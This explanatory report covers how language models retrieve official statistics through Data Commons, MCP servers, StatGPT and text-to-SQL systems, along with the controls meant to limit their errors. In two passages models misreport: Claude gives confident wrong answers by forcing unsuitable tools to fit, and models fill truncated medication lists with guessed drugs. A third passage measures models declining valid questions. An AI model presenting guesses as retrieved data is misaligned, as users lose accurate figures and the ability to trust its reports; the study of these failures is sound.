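Official statistics are harder to query than most benchmark databases, because agencies publish thousands of similar series and often label them with codes. Google, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and a US government team have all built software that lets a language model request figures from a structured store of official data. In the tests that Google and the US team ran, models nearly always correctly copied the figures they received. They had much more trouble getting the right figure, and Google's system often had no data for the question.

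### Google's Data Commons

Data Commons is Google's free collection of public statistics. By September 2024 it had more than 250 billion data points from sources such as the United Nations, census bureaus and health ministries. These sources use different formats and names for the same things, so Google converts the data to a shared vocabulary. It then joins the data into a knowledge graph, a structured store that links items such as places and measures through named relations. Software can then request an unemployment rate for California or for France in the same way.

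The collection covers the United States far better than other countries. Radhakrishnan and colleagues count over 180,000 statistical variables for the US as a whole and over 100,000 at county level. The number drops steeply for other rich countries and further for the rest of the world. Figures for states or districts outside the US are scarce.

People could search Data Commons in ordinary language before Google connected it to a chatbot. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that there are "no fears of hallucinations" in this search, because the language model only translates the question into Data Commons' vocabulary. Like Tebrake's promise for the IMF's system, this assurance covers only the stored value. The search can still return the wrong one for the question, and Google's own results show how much the choice of value matters.

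### DataGemma's first design: a question beside each number

In September 2024, Google released DataGemma, a set of experimental models trained to use Data Commons. In one of its two designs, called retrieval interleaved generation, the model writes its answer as usual but puts a question next to each statistic. In an example from Chen and Ramaswami (2024), *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons*, the model writes its own figure for California's population, 39 million, together with the question "What is the population of California?"

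Google's team had the model write plain-language questions rather than database queries because Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their identifiers would be impractical. A plain-language question mostly repeats words already in the model's sentence. The training set had only about 400 answers, which a larger model annotated and people corrected.

Separate software then turns each question into a query. For "What is the unemployment rate in California?", it would work like this:

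1. An embedding search matches "unemployment rate" to a variable in Data Commons.
2. A program that recognises place names matches "California" to the identifier for the state.
3. A set of text patterns checks for words that signal a ranking, a comparison or a change over time.
4. The software chooses a query template that fits, fills in the identifiers and requests the data.
5. Data Commons returns a value, usually a single number with its unit and source.

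The first step is the riskiest because an embedding search finds the closest match, which may be a different measure if Data Commons lacks the right one.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote 101 queries and used them to test models with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters. Evaluators checked each value that Data Commons returned and the number the model had written from memory.

| | 7B model | 27B model |
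|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to Data Commons | 793 | 407 |
| Values returned | 366 | 114 |
| Database value right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own number right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The percentages are shares of the values returned. The database was a far better source than the models' memory, but about four in ten of its values were still wrong for the sentence. Most often, the search had returned a related variable, often because the right one was missing. This accounted for 26.5% of the smaller model's values and 21.1% of the larger model's. In another 7%, the model's question didn't properly describe the statistic.

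Which number the user sees also matters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show both the model's number and the database value so that the user can compare them, whereas Chen and Ramaswami describe a system that replaces the model's number with the database value. For the 27B model, replacement would correct 56 of the 114 numbers but introduce errors in 8 of the 19 that the model already had right.

Google's figures for coverage, the share of questions that get a response, are hard to reconcile. Radhakrishnan and colleagues state that Data Commons responded to about 23–24% of the models' questions, but 366 values for 793 questions is 46%, and 114 for 407 is 28%. The reasons they list for missing responses account for 41% and 60% of the questions, which would leave 59% and 40% answered. The 23–24% could be an average over the 101 queries that weights each answer equally, however many numbers it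 contains, but they don't explain it. The counts in the table are probably the better guide because the accuracy figures use them too.

By those counts, the 7B model got a correct database value for 211 of the 793 numbers it marked (27%), and the 27B model got one for 67 of 407 (16%). When Data Commons returned nothing, the only number available was the one the model had generated.

### DataGemma's second design: tables before the answer

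The second design fetches the data before generating the answer. A small DataGemma model turns the user's query into several simple questions of the form "What is this measure in this place?" Data Commons returns tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer from them and the original query.

The tables can be very long because a comparison may need data for every US state or 194 countries over many years. The input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000. But a model can use such tables to find which county has the highest asthma rate, which it can't do from a few retrieved passages.

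Google's team also tried giving the small model the full list of variables, so that its queries would cover only data that existed. This worked much worse. A query about the "healthiest countries" matches many variables, and the model was bad at narrowing them down.

| | 9B model with tables | 27B model with tables | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 101 queries answered with statistics | 24% | 29% | 9% |
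| Numbers stated | 210 | 190 | 28 |
| Numbers right | 98.6% | 98.9% | 39% |

The 99% is impressive, but it measures only whether the numbers in the answer matched the fetched tables. Numbers from a table for the wrong year or measure would still count if Gemini copied them correctly. Gemini alone had no tables to copy from, so its 39% must come from a different check. That figure is also rough, since it represents 11 of 28 numbers, from only about nine answers.

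Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the numbers. Evaluators judged 6.1% of 82 inferences wrong with the 9B model and 19.5% of 123 wrong with the 27B model. One kind of error was leaving out a country that belonged in a top five. Evaluators judged another 22.0% of inferences with the 9B model and 4.1% with the 27B model to be unsupported by the data, such as concluding from a median age of 35 that a place has many young professionals and families. The two categories together come to 28% and 24%, so the models differ less overall than they do in wrong inferences alone.

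The authors did much of the rating themselves and acknowledge this as a limitation. Outside raters mostly preferred the answers with Data Commons figures, but they judged helpfulness and did not check the numbers.

### The trade-off between coverage and accuracy

The 58% measures whether the database value was right for the sentence, while the 99% measures only whether the model copied its table correctly, so the two figures don't show that the second design is far more accurate than the first. Many failures that would lower accuracy in the first design instead lower coverage in the second. When the 9B model's queries got no answer from the data, the model had generated incomplete or incorrect questions in 40.3% of cases, Data Commons lacked the data in 37.5%, and Gemini had received tables but didn't use them in 11.1%.

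A developer can trade coverage for accuracy by making the search stricter. Suppose the first design had returned no value whenever the search found only a related variable. The 7B model would have received 269 values instead of 366, and 211 of those 269 would have been right. Accuracy would have risen from 58% to 78%, while coverage would have fallen from 46% to 34%. For the 27B model, accuracy would have risen from 59% to 74%, and coverage would have fallen from 28% to 22%. This is the best case, because a real filter would also reject some correct values.

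An accuracy figure means little without the share of questions it applies to. A service that answers only questions about national unemployment could easily be right 99% of the time. Users also need to know how the model handles the other questions. Low coverage is only an inconvenience if the model declines to answer them, but if it answers from memory without indicating this, most users will assume that all its numbers come from the database.

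### The Data Commons MCP server

DataGemma needed specially trained models, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, makes this unnecessary. Under MCP, a data provider runs a server that offers tools, each with a description of its purpose and inputs. A chat application passes these descriptions to the model, which can then call the tools. The same server works with any model whose application supports the standard.

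Google released an MCP server for Data Commons in September 2025. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) suggests uses that range from asking what health data exists for Africa to generating a report on income and diabetes in US counties. The ONE Campaign, which promotes investment in Africa, was the first organisation to build on the server. Its tool searches tens of millions of health financing figures and can, for example, find the countries that depend most on foreign aid for health.

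At first, users had to run the server on their own computers. Data Commons has offered a free hosted version since February 2026. It works only with the public collection, so organisations that keep their own data in a private copy of Data Commons must still run their own server.

Neither announcement includes accuracy figures for the answers, and Google doesn't seem to have published a test since. The DataGemma results are the nearest evidence, but they are more than two years old. Today's models can probably write better questions and retry failed searches. However, they can't retrieve data that Data Commons doesn't have, and such gaps were the main reason for missing responses in the first DataGemma design.

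### Identifiers and the World Bank's tools

Some MCP tools require the model to supply the exact code for a series. The World Bank's guide for statistical offices, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination*, gives an example in which a user asks for Nigeria's GDP growth rate in 2020. The model calls a tool with the indicator code `NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG`, the country code `NGA`, and 2020 as both the first and last year. The tool returns the official value.

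The World Bank's codes for GDP growth and growth in GDP per person differ only in that the first contains `MKTP` and the second `PCAP`. A model that recalled the wrong code when looking up Nigeria's growth in 2020 would receive a real World Bank figure for the wrong measure, with no error message. The risk is similar to choosing the wrong column in SQL, but the codes are harder for a reader to check.

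A server can include a list of codes in the instructions it sends to the model, but the model may not use the list. In *LLM within MCP Matters*, Cho and Choi (2026) ran 54,000 trials with 24 models on a server for legal information. Without a search tool, 23 of the models used the supplied reference data at least 98% of the time, but when a search tool was available, nine used it less than 15% of the time. Three changes to the instructions, applied together, brought 20 of the models to at least 86%, but single changes made some models worse.

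This measures only whether models used the list. A model that ignores the list and searches instead may still find the correct code, but more slowly. Even so, a statistical office can't assume that a model will use its code list just because the server supplied it.

The World Bank also runs an MCP server for Data360, its development data platform. According to the World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, a model can search for indicators, check their metadata (what the data measures and how) and see which breakdowns exist before it requests a time series. This is safer than recalling an indicator code from memory, although the model still has to choose among the search results.

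### The US Digital Corps pilot

The US Digital Corps, a government fellowship for early-career technologists, tested whether MCP servers help models retrieve federal data. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used two very different datasets. CDC PLACES has health estimates for counties, towns and smaller areas, which the CDC models from a survey called the BRFSS. One of the pilot's example questions is what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The other dataset, USAspending, combines records of federal contracts, grants and loans from more than 400 sources.

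The pilot had three rounds, with different models:

| Round | Models | What the team tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (July 2025) | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Questions put to the free chatbots | 0% to 5% right on data retrieval |
| 2 (July 2025) | GPT-4.1 | Seven prompts with increasing help | Valid API queries 17% of the time |
| 3 (August 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Questions with and without MCP servers | 95% right with servers, 18% without |

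In the first round, the team asked each question ten times, each in a new chat. For PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 73% of the data retrieval trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. ChatGPT's errors usually came from mixing up years. The 2024 release of PLACES contains data from 2022, but models asked for a 2022 figure typically used the 2022 release, which has older data.

The same chatbots did well on questions about methods and definitions. ChatGPT got 93% of these right for PLACES and Gemini got 88%, and both got all of them right for USAspending. Ordinary web pages describe the methods, but the figures are in databases that a web search doesn't reach. People may trust a wrong number because the chatbot explains the dataset correctly and links to its website.

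In the second round, the team tried to find where the process fails. Naming the dataset or asking for citations barely helped. The team then asked GPT-4.1 to write a query for each dataset's API, the interface that software uses to request data. Only 17% of the queries were valid, which is four at most, since there were no more than 24 attempts. When the team pasted the correct API response into the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered essentially every question correctly. This agrees with the DataGemma result that a model given the right data rarely misreads a single value. The reading task was also easy, because each response contained only the data for one question, unlike the long IMF report that ChatGPT struggled with.

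For the third round, the team built an MCP server for each dataset. Claude answered all ten PLACES questions correctly with the server and none without it. One question was about dental visits in Arkansas, where Benton County had the highest rate in 2022, at 62.8%. With the USAspending server, Claude answered 17 of 19 questions correctly. One failure happened because part of the USAspending API was down, and the other was a partly correct answer.

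The headline figure of 95% is the plain average of 100% and 89.5%. Counting every question equally gives 27 of 29, or 93%. Seven of the 19 USAspending questions were about methods, which chatbots can answer from web pages, so neither figure measures data retrieval alone. The improvement over the 18% is still large, and it is the fairest comparison in the pilot because both conditions used Claude. Comparing 95% with the near-zero scores in the first round would mix the effect of the server with the effect of a different model. All of these models are now old, and a current agent that can write and run its own code may do much better without a server.

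The 19 questions were also ones the server could answer. USAspending has over a hundred API endpoints (separate addresses for different kinds of request), and the team had connected only some of them. Three other questions, such as how much the Department of Education had committed in direct payments to individuals in 2020, needed endpoints the team had not connected. If Claude got none of these right, it answered 17 of the 22 USAspending questions correctly, or 77%.

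The server sometimes made the answers to those three questions worse. Without it, Claude tended to say that it couldn't retrieve the data. With it, Claude tried to make the available tools fit the question and gave wrong answers. Mendoza and colleagues worry that users will trust a confident wrong answer more than an admission that there is no answer. They attribute the problem to their unfinished server rather than to MCP. That is fair, but every server has limits that users won't know. Three questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

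The pilot's answer key has faults like those in text-to-SQL benchmarks. One first-round question is which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The key lists Bradford County, with 5,110, or Putnam County, with 14,934 after adjusting for age. But the key also lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, a rate of 9.0%, which implies that the county has more than two million adults. Even if only 1% of them had depression, Miami-Dade would have more adults with depression than Putnam. Whoever wrote the key apparently looked up the highest rate instead of the highest number.

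### StatGPT and its promise of exact figures

The IMF developed StatGPT, its system for querying official statistics, with the software company EPAM. A public preview has been available since June 2026. The IMF published its paper on StatGPT in March, along with the test in which ChatGPT got at most 34% of growth figures right. Tebrake and colleagues write that StatGPT retrieves the exact published figures "every time", because the language model writes a query and never generates the statistic.

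StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guidance file in the project's code, lists the steps the system follows. The system first tidies up the user's request and picks out the countries and time period. It then searches for indicators by keyword and meaning, uses a language model to help choose among them, and identifies the datasets that contain them. After checking that the data is available, it sends a query in SDMX, a standard format statistical agencies use to exchange data, and displays the result.

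The promise of exactness is believable for the last of these steps, because once the query is fixed, the database returns whatever the agency has published. The user also gets a table, so they don't have to rely on a sentence the model wrote. This helps because, as the World Bank warns on its data blog, a model can retrieve the correct figure and then round it or merge it with others in a way that changes its meaning. The promise doesn't extend to numbers that StatGPT finds by searching the web or retrieving text from publications, which carry the usual risks of text retrieval.

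The promise is much weaker for the steps before the query, because StatGPT can return an exact published figure every time and still take it from the wrong series. The *GTDC Portal User Guide*, the system's user guide from Global Trusted Data Commons (the IMF team's planned index of official statistics, which isn't part of Google's Data Commons), shows a user asking for "Japan's government debt for 2023". StatGPT replies that two datasets are relevant. The *World Economic Outlook* has government debt as a percentage of GDP and in yen, while the other dataset has "detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities". StatGPT asks the user to choose and recommends the *World Economic Outlook* for a general overview.

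Asking is much better than guessing, and the recommendation is sensible, but the second option isn't Japan's government debt. When the user in the example picks it, StatGPT asks for the countries in which Japan holds these investments, such as the United States or Germany, so the figures would be for other governments' debt that Japanese investors own. A user who knows little about the subject could easily pick this option because it sounds more detailed, and would then receive exact official figures for the wrong debt.

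The first option also leaves open whether debt is gross or net. In Tebrake's example, the two differed by about 26 percentage points of GDP. A clearly labeled table would let users notice which one it contains, if they know the distinction exists.

Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable make a similar point about metadata in their Data Stewards commentary, *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*. Without good descriptions of each series, even a well-designed system can return the wrong series, unit or period. It might, for example, treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find. Verhulst and Zable otherwise support the IMF's approach, and they think the agencies that publish the data will have to do much of the work of preventing such errors.

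No independent test of StatGPT's accuracy seems to exist. EPAM reports that more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 on eight public datasets. The testers knew official statistics well, so they were probably better than most users at phrasing a request and noticing a wrong series.

### A test on Dutch official statistics

*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how hard it is to find the right series. The benchmark uses 2,241 tables published by Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical office, and has 2,559 questions in English and Dutch, of which 607 form the test set. The model has to search more than a thousand tables in each language, whereas BIRD and Spider 2.0 specify which database to use for each question.

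The tables are hard to read because most of their contents are codes. In a table on schools, for example, `A041906` stands for schools with fewer than 101 pupils. The benchmark provides a knowledge graph with labels, definitions and units, and the model has to look up the codes there before it can write a query.

One question asks for the average number of students at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The SQL needs only one table, one average and a few filters. The hard part is finding the right table and the codes for primary schools, Roman Catholic schools, small schools and the two school years.

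The expected answer is 13,755, the total number of pupils in all such schools, averaged over the two years. Many people would take the question to mean the average number of pupils per school, which can't be more than 100 for schools of this size. A system could therefore choose the right table and codes and still need careful wording to avoid a misunderstanding.

Current models did badly. GPT 6 had the highest execution accuracy in English, returning the expected result for 10% of the test questions (about 30 of 308). Qwen 3.8 had the highest in Dutch, at 5%. By comparison, the best scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow are above 80%.

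Execution accuracy probably understates the models' ability, since it gives no credit for a nearly correct result. Lageweg and colleagues also score how close a query comes to the right data, and the best models reached 0.62 out of 1 in both languages, so they often found part of it. That might satisfy an analyst who wants a starting point, but it is little use to someone who wants one specific figure.

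The test didn't include StatGPT, so the 10% figure doesn't estimate how StatGPT would perform. StatGPT has its own indicator search and can ask users what they mean. A fair test would give it ordinary questions for which experts have already agreed on the right series, then count how often it returns that series, asks a useful question, or returns something else.

In such a test, the experts would need to read definitions closely, because tables with similar names can measure different things. Lageweg and colleagues mention that "green energy" includes biomass in one Dutch table and excludes it in another. A municipality may have its own figures one year and be part of a larger municipality the next. The method for calculating electricity prices in the Dutch consumer price index changed in 2023, so a query that compares prices before and after that year can return two exact official figures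 that aren't comparable.

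## Limiting errors before and after the query

A database runs any query that follows the rules of SQL, so developers have to add their own controls to stop wrong queries. Before the query runs, software can restrict it to approved measures, check it against a list of rules, ask users what they mean, or refuse. Afterwards, software rather than the model can write the number into the sentence. In recent tests, these controls worked well against errors that somebody had foreseen and written a rule for, but much less well when the model had to notice a problem by itself, such as an ambiguous question.

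### Approved measures and joins

A semantic layer is a set of approved definitions that connects the user's words to the tables. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), it gives the model a fixed vocabulary, defines each measure, and limits the joins and filters a query may use. For the made-up state with two counties, an entry might look like this:

```
measure: dental_visit_share
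description: Share of adults who saw a dentist in the past 12 months
table: visits_2024
formula: SUM(adults * saw_dentist) / SUM(adults)
joins: none
```

The model uses the measure's description to check whether the measure fits the question, and software uses its formula to build the query. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes a system that divides the work this way.

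Some semantic layers only provide guidance to the model. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested one that was a document of about 9,000 characters, given to the model along with the schema. Three models answered 99 questions about a retail database, getting 46% to 51% right without the document and 68% to 69% with it. One typical error involved a table of each product's daily stock. Models added up the daily counts and reported about 1,000 times the real stock, whereas the document contained an instruction to use the latest count.

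Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. Their comparison is fair because only the document changed, but an analyst who knew the dataset well wrote that document. Even so, nearly a third of the answers were wrong.

Other semantic layers are binding, because the model can't write its own SQL. Ai (2026) built such a system for an insurance database in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*. Software finds the approved measures and the permitted routes between tables, and the model chooses among them. Other software then writes the query. If a join could duplicate rows, the query adds up each measure separately before joining the results, which avoids fan traps.

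Ai ran 38 questions three times each and compared the system with a model that wrote SQL directly from the schema:

| Outcome of 114 runs | Direct SQL | Query built by software |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 113 |
| Right on this data, but probably by luck | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong | 29 | 0 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |

The zero is impressive, but Ai developed the system while looking at these questions and removed six others after seeing the results. With all 44 questions included, the system was right in all three runs for 86% of them, compared with 50% for direct SQL. Ai acknowledges that the direct model never received the approved definitions, so the test can't separate their benefit from that of having software write the query.

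### Which dental answers each control stops

The table shows which of the four answers to the dentist question each control stops:

| Control | 62% (right) | 70% (averages the counties) | 65% (counts county B three times) | 75% (makes both errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database's error messages | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A check for the approved formula | Passes | Stopped | Passes | Stopped |
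| A check for approved joins | Passes | Passes | Stopped | Stopped |
| Asking whether the user means all adults or the average county | Passes | Becomes 62% | Passes | Becomes 65% |
| Software that builds the query from the approved entry | Passes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Refusal because nobody has defined the measure | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The row for the clarifying question shows the result if the user wants all adults. The question corrects the average but doesn't affect the join, because the user doesn't know that the query uses the `clinics` table.

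These controls depend on correct definitions. If somebody had approved `AVG(saw_dentist)` as the formula, the check would accept 70% and reject 62%. Strict rules also block some legitimate questions. For example, an entry that allows no joins would prevent a user from finding the share of adults who saw a dentist in counties that have a clinic.

### GROUND

Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, combines most of these controls in one system. The model receives the approved measures, joins and filters, together with a rule about which rows the user may see. A regional manager of car dealerships, for example, may see only figures for the West. The model then writes a query or declines. Software checks the query for:

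- tables or columns that don't exist
- unapproved formulas or joins
- double counting
- missing filters
- data the user may not see
- needlessly large searches

If the query fails, the software sends the model a list of the problems, and the model can revise the query up to three times or decline.

Pillai, a data engineer at Cox Automotive, tested GROUND on 100 questions about invented car dealership data and 40 about real US road-safety complaints. The three simpler systems in the comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The error columns give shares of all questions, and "right" is the share of correct results among questions that needed a query.

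| System | Dealership data: missing filter | Access violation | Right | Road-safety data: missing filter | Access violation | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 78% | 78% | 0% | 73% | 33% | 65% |
| Retrieved table descriptions | 53% | 53% | 0% | 63% | 25% | 62% |
| Approved definitions, no checks | 0% | 35% | 50% | 0% | 33% | 68% |
| GROUND | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

According to the paper's conclusion, the simpler systems dropped required filters on 50–73% of questions, but the ranges in its tables are 53–78% for the dealership data and 63–73% for the road-safety data. The ranges in the tables exclude the system with approved definitions, which dropped none.

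The failures of the first two systems are less serious than they look. These systems weren't given the company's rule that "service revenue" in the dealership data counts only posted items on closed orders from retail customers at active dealers. A missing filter also doesn't always change the answer. Given only the schema, the model omitted a filter on 73% of the road-safety questions but got 65% of the results right, so many of its incomplete queries must have returned the correct values.

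Pillai concludes that access rules need enforcement and that definitions alone aren't enough. However, the system with definitions never received the access rules, whereas GROUND had both the rules and the checks. Only 9 of the 82 dealership questions that called for a query needed any revision, so most of GROUND's first drafts passed the checks. This suggests that telling the model the rules prevented most violations and that the checks caught the rest. A test with the rules but no checks would show whether this is right.

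GROUND's zero violation counts are also weaker evidence than its accuracy, because the same code screened the queries and scored them. If that code can't detect a violation, the query counts as clean. A query can also pass every check and still be wrong. On deliberately difficult road-safety questions, GROUND with the open model Llama 3.3 had no missing filters or access violations, but only 25% of its results were correct.

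The difficult set had 40 questions, and 16 of them asked for plausible measures that nobody had defined. GROUND with Claude Opus 4.8 invented a measure on three of the 40 questions (7.5%). For instance, when a user asked for the "year-over-year change" in complaints, it wrote its own growth formula in all three runs. Many users would be happy with that calculation, but the system should have declined because nobody had approved the formula. The software checks a formula only against the definitions it has, so recognising an undefined measure depends largely on the model's judgment.

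A single-author test on invented data can show that a mechanism works as intended and can find real failures, but it can't show how often the system would fail elsewhere, because the same person chose the rules, the questions and the correct answers. The road-safety test is stronger evidence, since its data is real and Pillai wrote the reference queries by hand instead of generating them from the definitions. Pillai has also released the benchmark, so others can repeat the tests. GROUND was more accurate than the schema-only system, but it used about five times as many tokens and took 1.3 times as long.

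### Asking and refusing

GROUND was hardly better than the model with only a schema at declining questions it should not answer. Of 18 such dealership questions, GROUND declined 17 and the schema-only model declined 16. These questions were probably too easy to show much of a difference.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder and much larger test. It uses flawed versions of 1,800 questions from the Spider and BIRD benchmarks, made, for example, by removing a necessary condition or asking for something the database doesn't contain. In one example, a user asks about the "person with id 5", but the database has no table of people. A model may silently assume that the user means an actor and write a query that runs.

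Sixteen models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received both versions under three instructions:

| Instruction | Flaws noticed | Valid questions for which the model wrote SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% |

Under the plain instruction, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49% of the flaws. The last instruction is false for the valid questions, so it mainly tests how readily a model follows a prompt that is wrong. Qwen3.5-397B almost always followed it, writing SQL for only 0.4% of the valid questions.

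The milder warning looks worthwhile on this benchmark because half the questions are flawed, but the share is probably much smaller in ordinary use. If 10 of every 100 questions were flawed, models given the warning would, on average, detect three or four more of them but fail to answer about eight more valid questions. The tradeoff depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro would detect about four more flawed questions and fail to answer fewer than one additional valid question.

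Models had the most trouble noticing ambiguity. With the milder warning, they noticed 97% of contradictions within a question but only 24% of ambiguous references and 19% of questions with an unclear purpose. Ambiguous questions also caused 69% of the failures of the best model that Zhu and Choi trained, so a system that asks for clarification only when the model notices a problem will miss most of the cases where asking would help. Developers can reduce this risk by writing fixed rules for common ambiguities, such as always asking whether "government debt" means gross or net.

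Another option is to block questions the database can't answer before the model writes any SQL. *LatentRefusal* (2026) proposes doing this with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. This avoids generating and comparing several queries, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that use a commercial model through an API usually don't have.

### From the result to the sentence

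Once the query has returned the right rows, the model can still spoil them in several ways:

- **Rounding:** If the share of adults who saw a dentist fell from 62.4% to 61.6%, both figures round to 62%, and a summary could wrongly report no change.
- **Units:** The result 0.62 becomes "0.62%".
- **Truncated rows:** A query returns the first ten counties, and the model describes them as all the counties.
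- **Unsupported conclusions:** The model explains a low share by a shortage of dentists, although the query returned nothing about its causes.

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for statements that went beyond the data. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives a model a database but no question. The model explores the database and writes up its findings. The databases contain hospital records, data from wearable devices, and company accounts. The researchers sampled 1,850 findings from ten models and compared each with everything the model had received.

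Average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next. The highest rate on a single database was 9.1%, for MiniMax-M2 on hospital records. The sample averages about 60 findings per model and database, so that rate may represent only a few cases.

These rates are low partly because Liu and colleagues used an unusual definition, counting only true statements that the model couldn't have inferred from its data. They wanted to know whether models were drawing on memorised facts. False statements don't count, so a rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of the findings were right. In a separate review of 206 failures, the researchers found models that mistook a falling trend for a rising one. Stronger models often made assumptions that the data didn't fully support, much as Google's DataGemma drew wrong conclusions from correct tables.

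The most worrying example comes from the hospital records, where models often added `LIMIT` to their queries, which caps the number of rows the database returns, and so received incomplete lists of a patient's medications. They then filled in other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the same condition. The guesses that Liu and colleagues counted were correct, but a reader couldn't have distinguished them from wrong ones. Software could make this error less likely by returning the total number of rows with every shortened list, so that the model receives "10 of 37" along with the ten names.

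### Letting software insert the number

The surest way to stop a model from miscopying a number is to have software insert it. The model writes a sentence with a placeholder, such as "{dental_visit_share} of adults saw a dentist", and the software replaces the placeholder with "62%". The software can also apply fixed rules for units and rounding.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps with summaries of clinical trials. In one design, the model wrote freely from the data. In another, the model chose which values to report and software put them into a template. In a third, called claim-locked reporting, software fixed each claim in advance, including its numbers, its direction and how strongly the summary could word it, and the model wrote only the connecting text.

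| Design | Summaries that reversed the result | Summaries with a harmful invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 12.0% | About 5.9% |
| Model chooses values, software inserts them | 14.3% | About 2.5% |
| Software fixes the whole claim | 0% | None found |

A result is reversed when the summary reports an increase but the trial found a decrease, or vice versa. Having software insert the values roughly halved the share of invented results but did not reduce reversals. The difference between 12.0% and 14.3% is probably due to chance, since each figure comes from 120 summaries of the same 30 trials.

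The third design nearly guarantees the 0% result, because the data already included the correct direction and the software carried it into the summary. Fan and colleagues also left out trials that found no significant difference, which are arguably the easiest to overstate. Their test shows that fixing a claim in advance keeps the model from changing it, but someone still has to make sure the claim is correct.

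A correct number can also support the wrong claim. In a brain-imaging study cited by Fan and colleagues, 10,041 connections differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight, but only 8 did after the analysis adjusted for body mass index. A template could insert 10,041 correctly and still leave readers thinking that obesity has a large effect of its own. In claim-locked reporting, the software always presents the two numbers together.

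Solatorio proposes a less restrictive design, in which the model still writes the number but attaches the identifier of the record it came from. Before displaying the answer, software compares the number with that record and marks it as verified if they match. Data providers can set the rules for a match, such as an exact match for drug doses or agreement to one decimal place for economic growth. Any number without an identifier stays unmarked. Solatorio doesn't report how often models attach the identifiers correctly.

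The matching rules can accept wrong figures. One of them rounds both numbers and accepts them if the results are equal. If it rounds to whole numbers, it would accept 6.4% for Philippine growth when the official figure is 5.7%, because both round to 6. A stricter rule would round only the official figure and require the model to write exactly that result.

Inserting or checking numbers cannot correct a wrong query. If the query counts county B three times, the database returns 65%, and the software inserts that figure or marks it as verified. The check also covers only the number, not the words around it. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returns Philippine growth for 2024 as 5.69201612823412, and the model writes that growth "is projected to be 5.69%". The software flags the rounding because the rule there requires an exact match. It cannot flag "projected", although nothing in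 the record indicates a projection.

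## Checking stated numbers against tables

A table fact-checker takes a sentence that already contains a number, such as "62% of adults saw a dentist", and decides whether the data supports it, contradicts it or is insufficient to judge it. An editor could run this check on an article before publication, and software could run it on a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. On small Wikipedia tables, the best systems are right about 94% of the time. On ClaimDB, a 2026 benchmark with large databases, the best of 30 models scored 83%, and more than half scored below 55%.

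### From a sentence to a verdict

The first step is to find the claim, and one sentence may contain several. Jo, Trummer and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets*, give the example of an article about suspensions in American football that mentions four lifetime bans, three for repeated substance abuse and one for gambling. Each of these three claims needs its own query. A sentence may also refer to a dataset without naming it, and the checker has to recognise the reference. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) lists this difficulty among the differences between checking data and checking text.

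Next, the checker has to find the data. Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, built 78,503 claims from 434 OECD tables that average about 600,000 rows each. Their system, which uses a small open model, found the right table only 32% of the time and the right data within it 18% of the time. On a human-reviewed sample, it judged 15.5% of the claims correctly, or 36% when the researchers gave it the right table. Random guessing would score about 50%, because every claim was either true or false. The system scored so low largely because more than half of its verdicts were "not enough information".

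The third step is to turn the claim into a query. This works like text-to-SQL, except that the checker leaves the stated number out of the query and then compares it with the result.

That comparison needs a tolerance for rounding. Jo and colleagues call a claim correct if some permitted way of rounding the query result gives the stated number:

p(q(D)) = e

Here D is the database, q is the query, e is the stated number and p is the rounding, which can be to any number of significant digits. A result of 61.8% therefore supports both "62%" and "60%". This is generous, since a result of 57.5% would also support "60%". But a checker with no tolerance rejects sentences that most people would accept. In the OECD project, Llama 3.3 often labeled claims false if the figure had been rounded at all, until Devasier and colleagues changed its instructions. A stricter rule could take the precision from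 the claim, so that "62%" covers results from 61.5% to 62.5% and "62.0%" covers only 61.95% to 62.05%.

Finally, the checker gives a verdict. The instructions in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) allow "not verifiable" only after the model has examined the data. This matters because a failed search can look the same as a real gap in the data.

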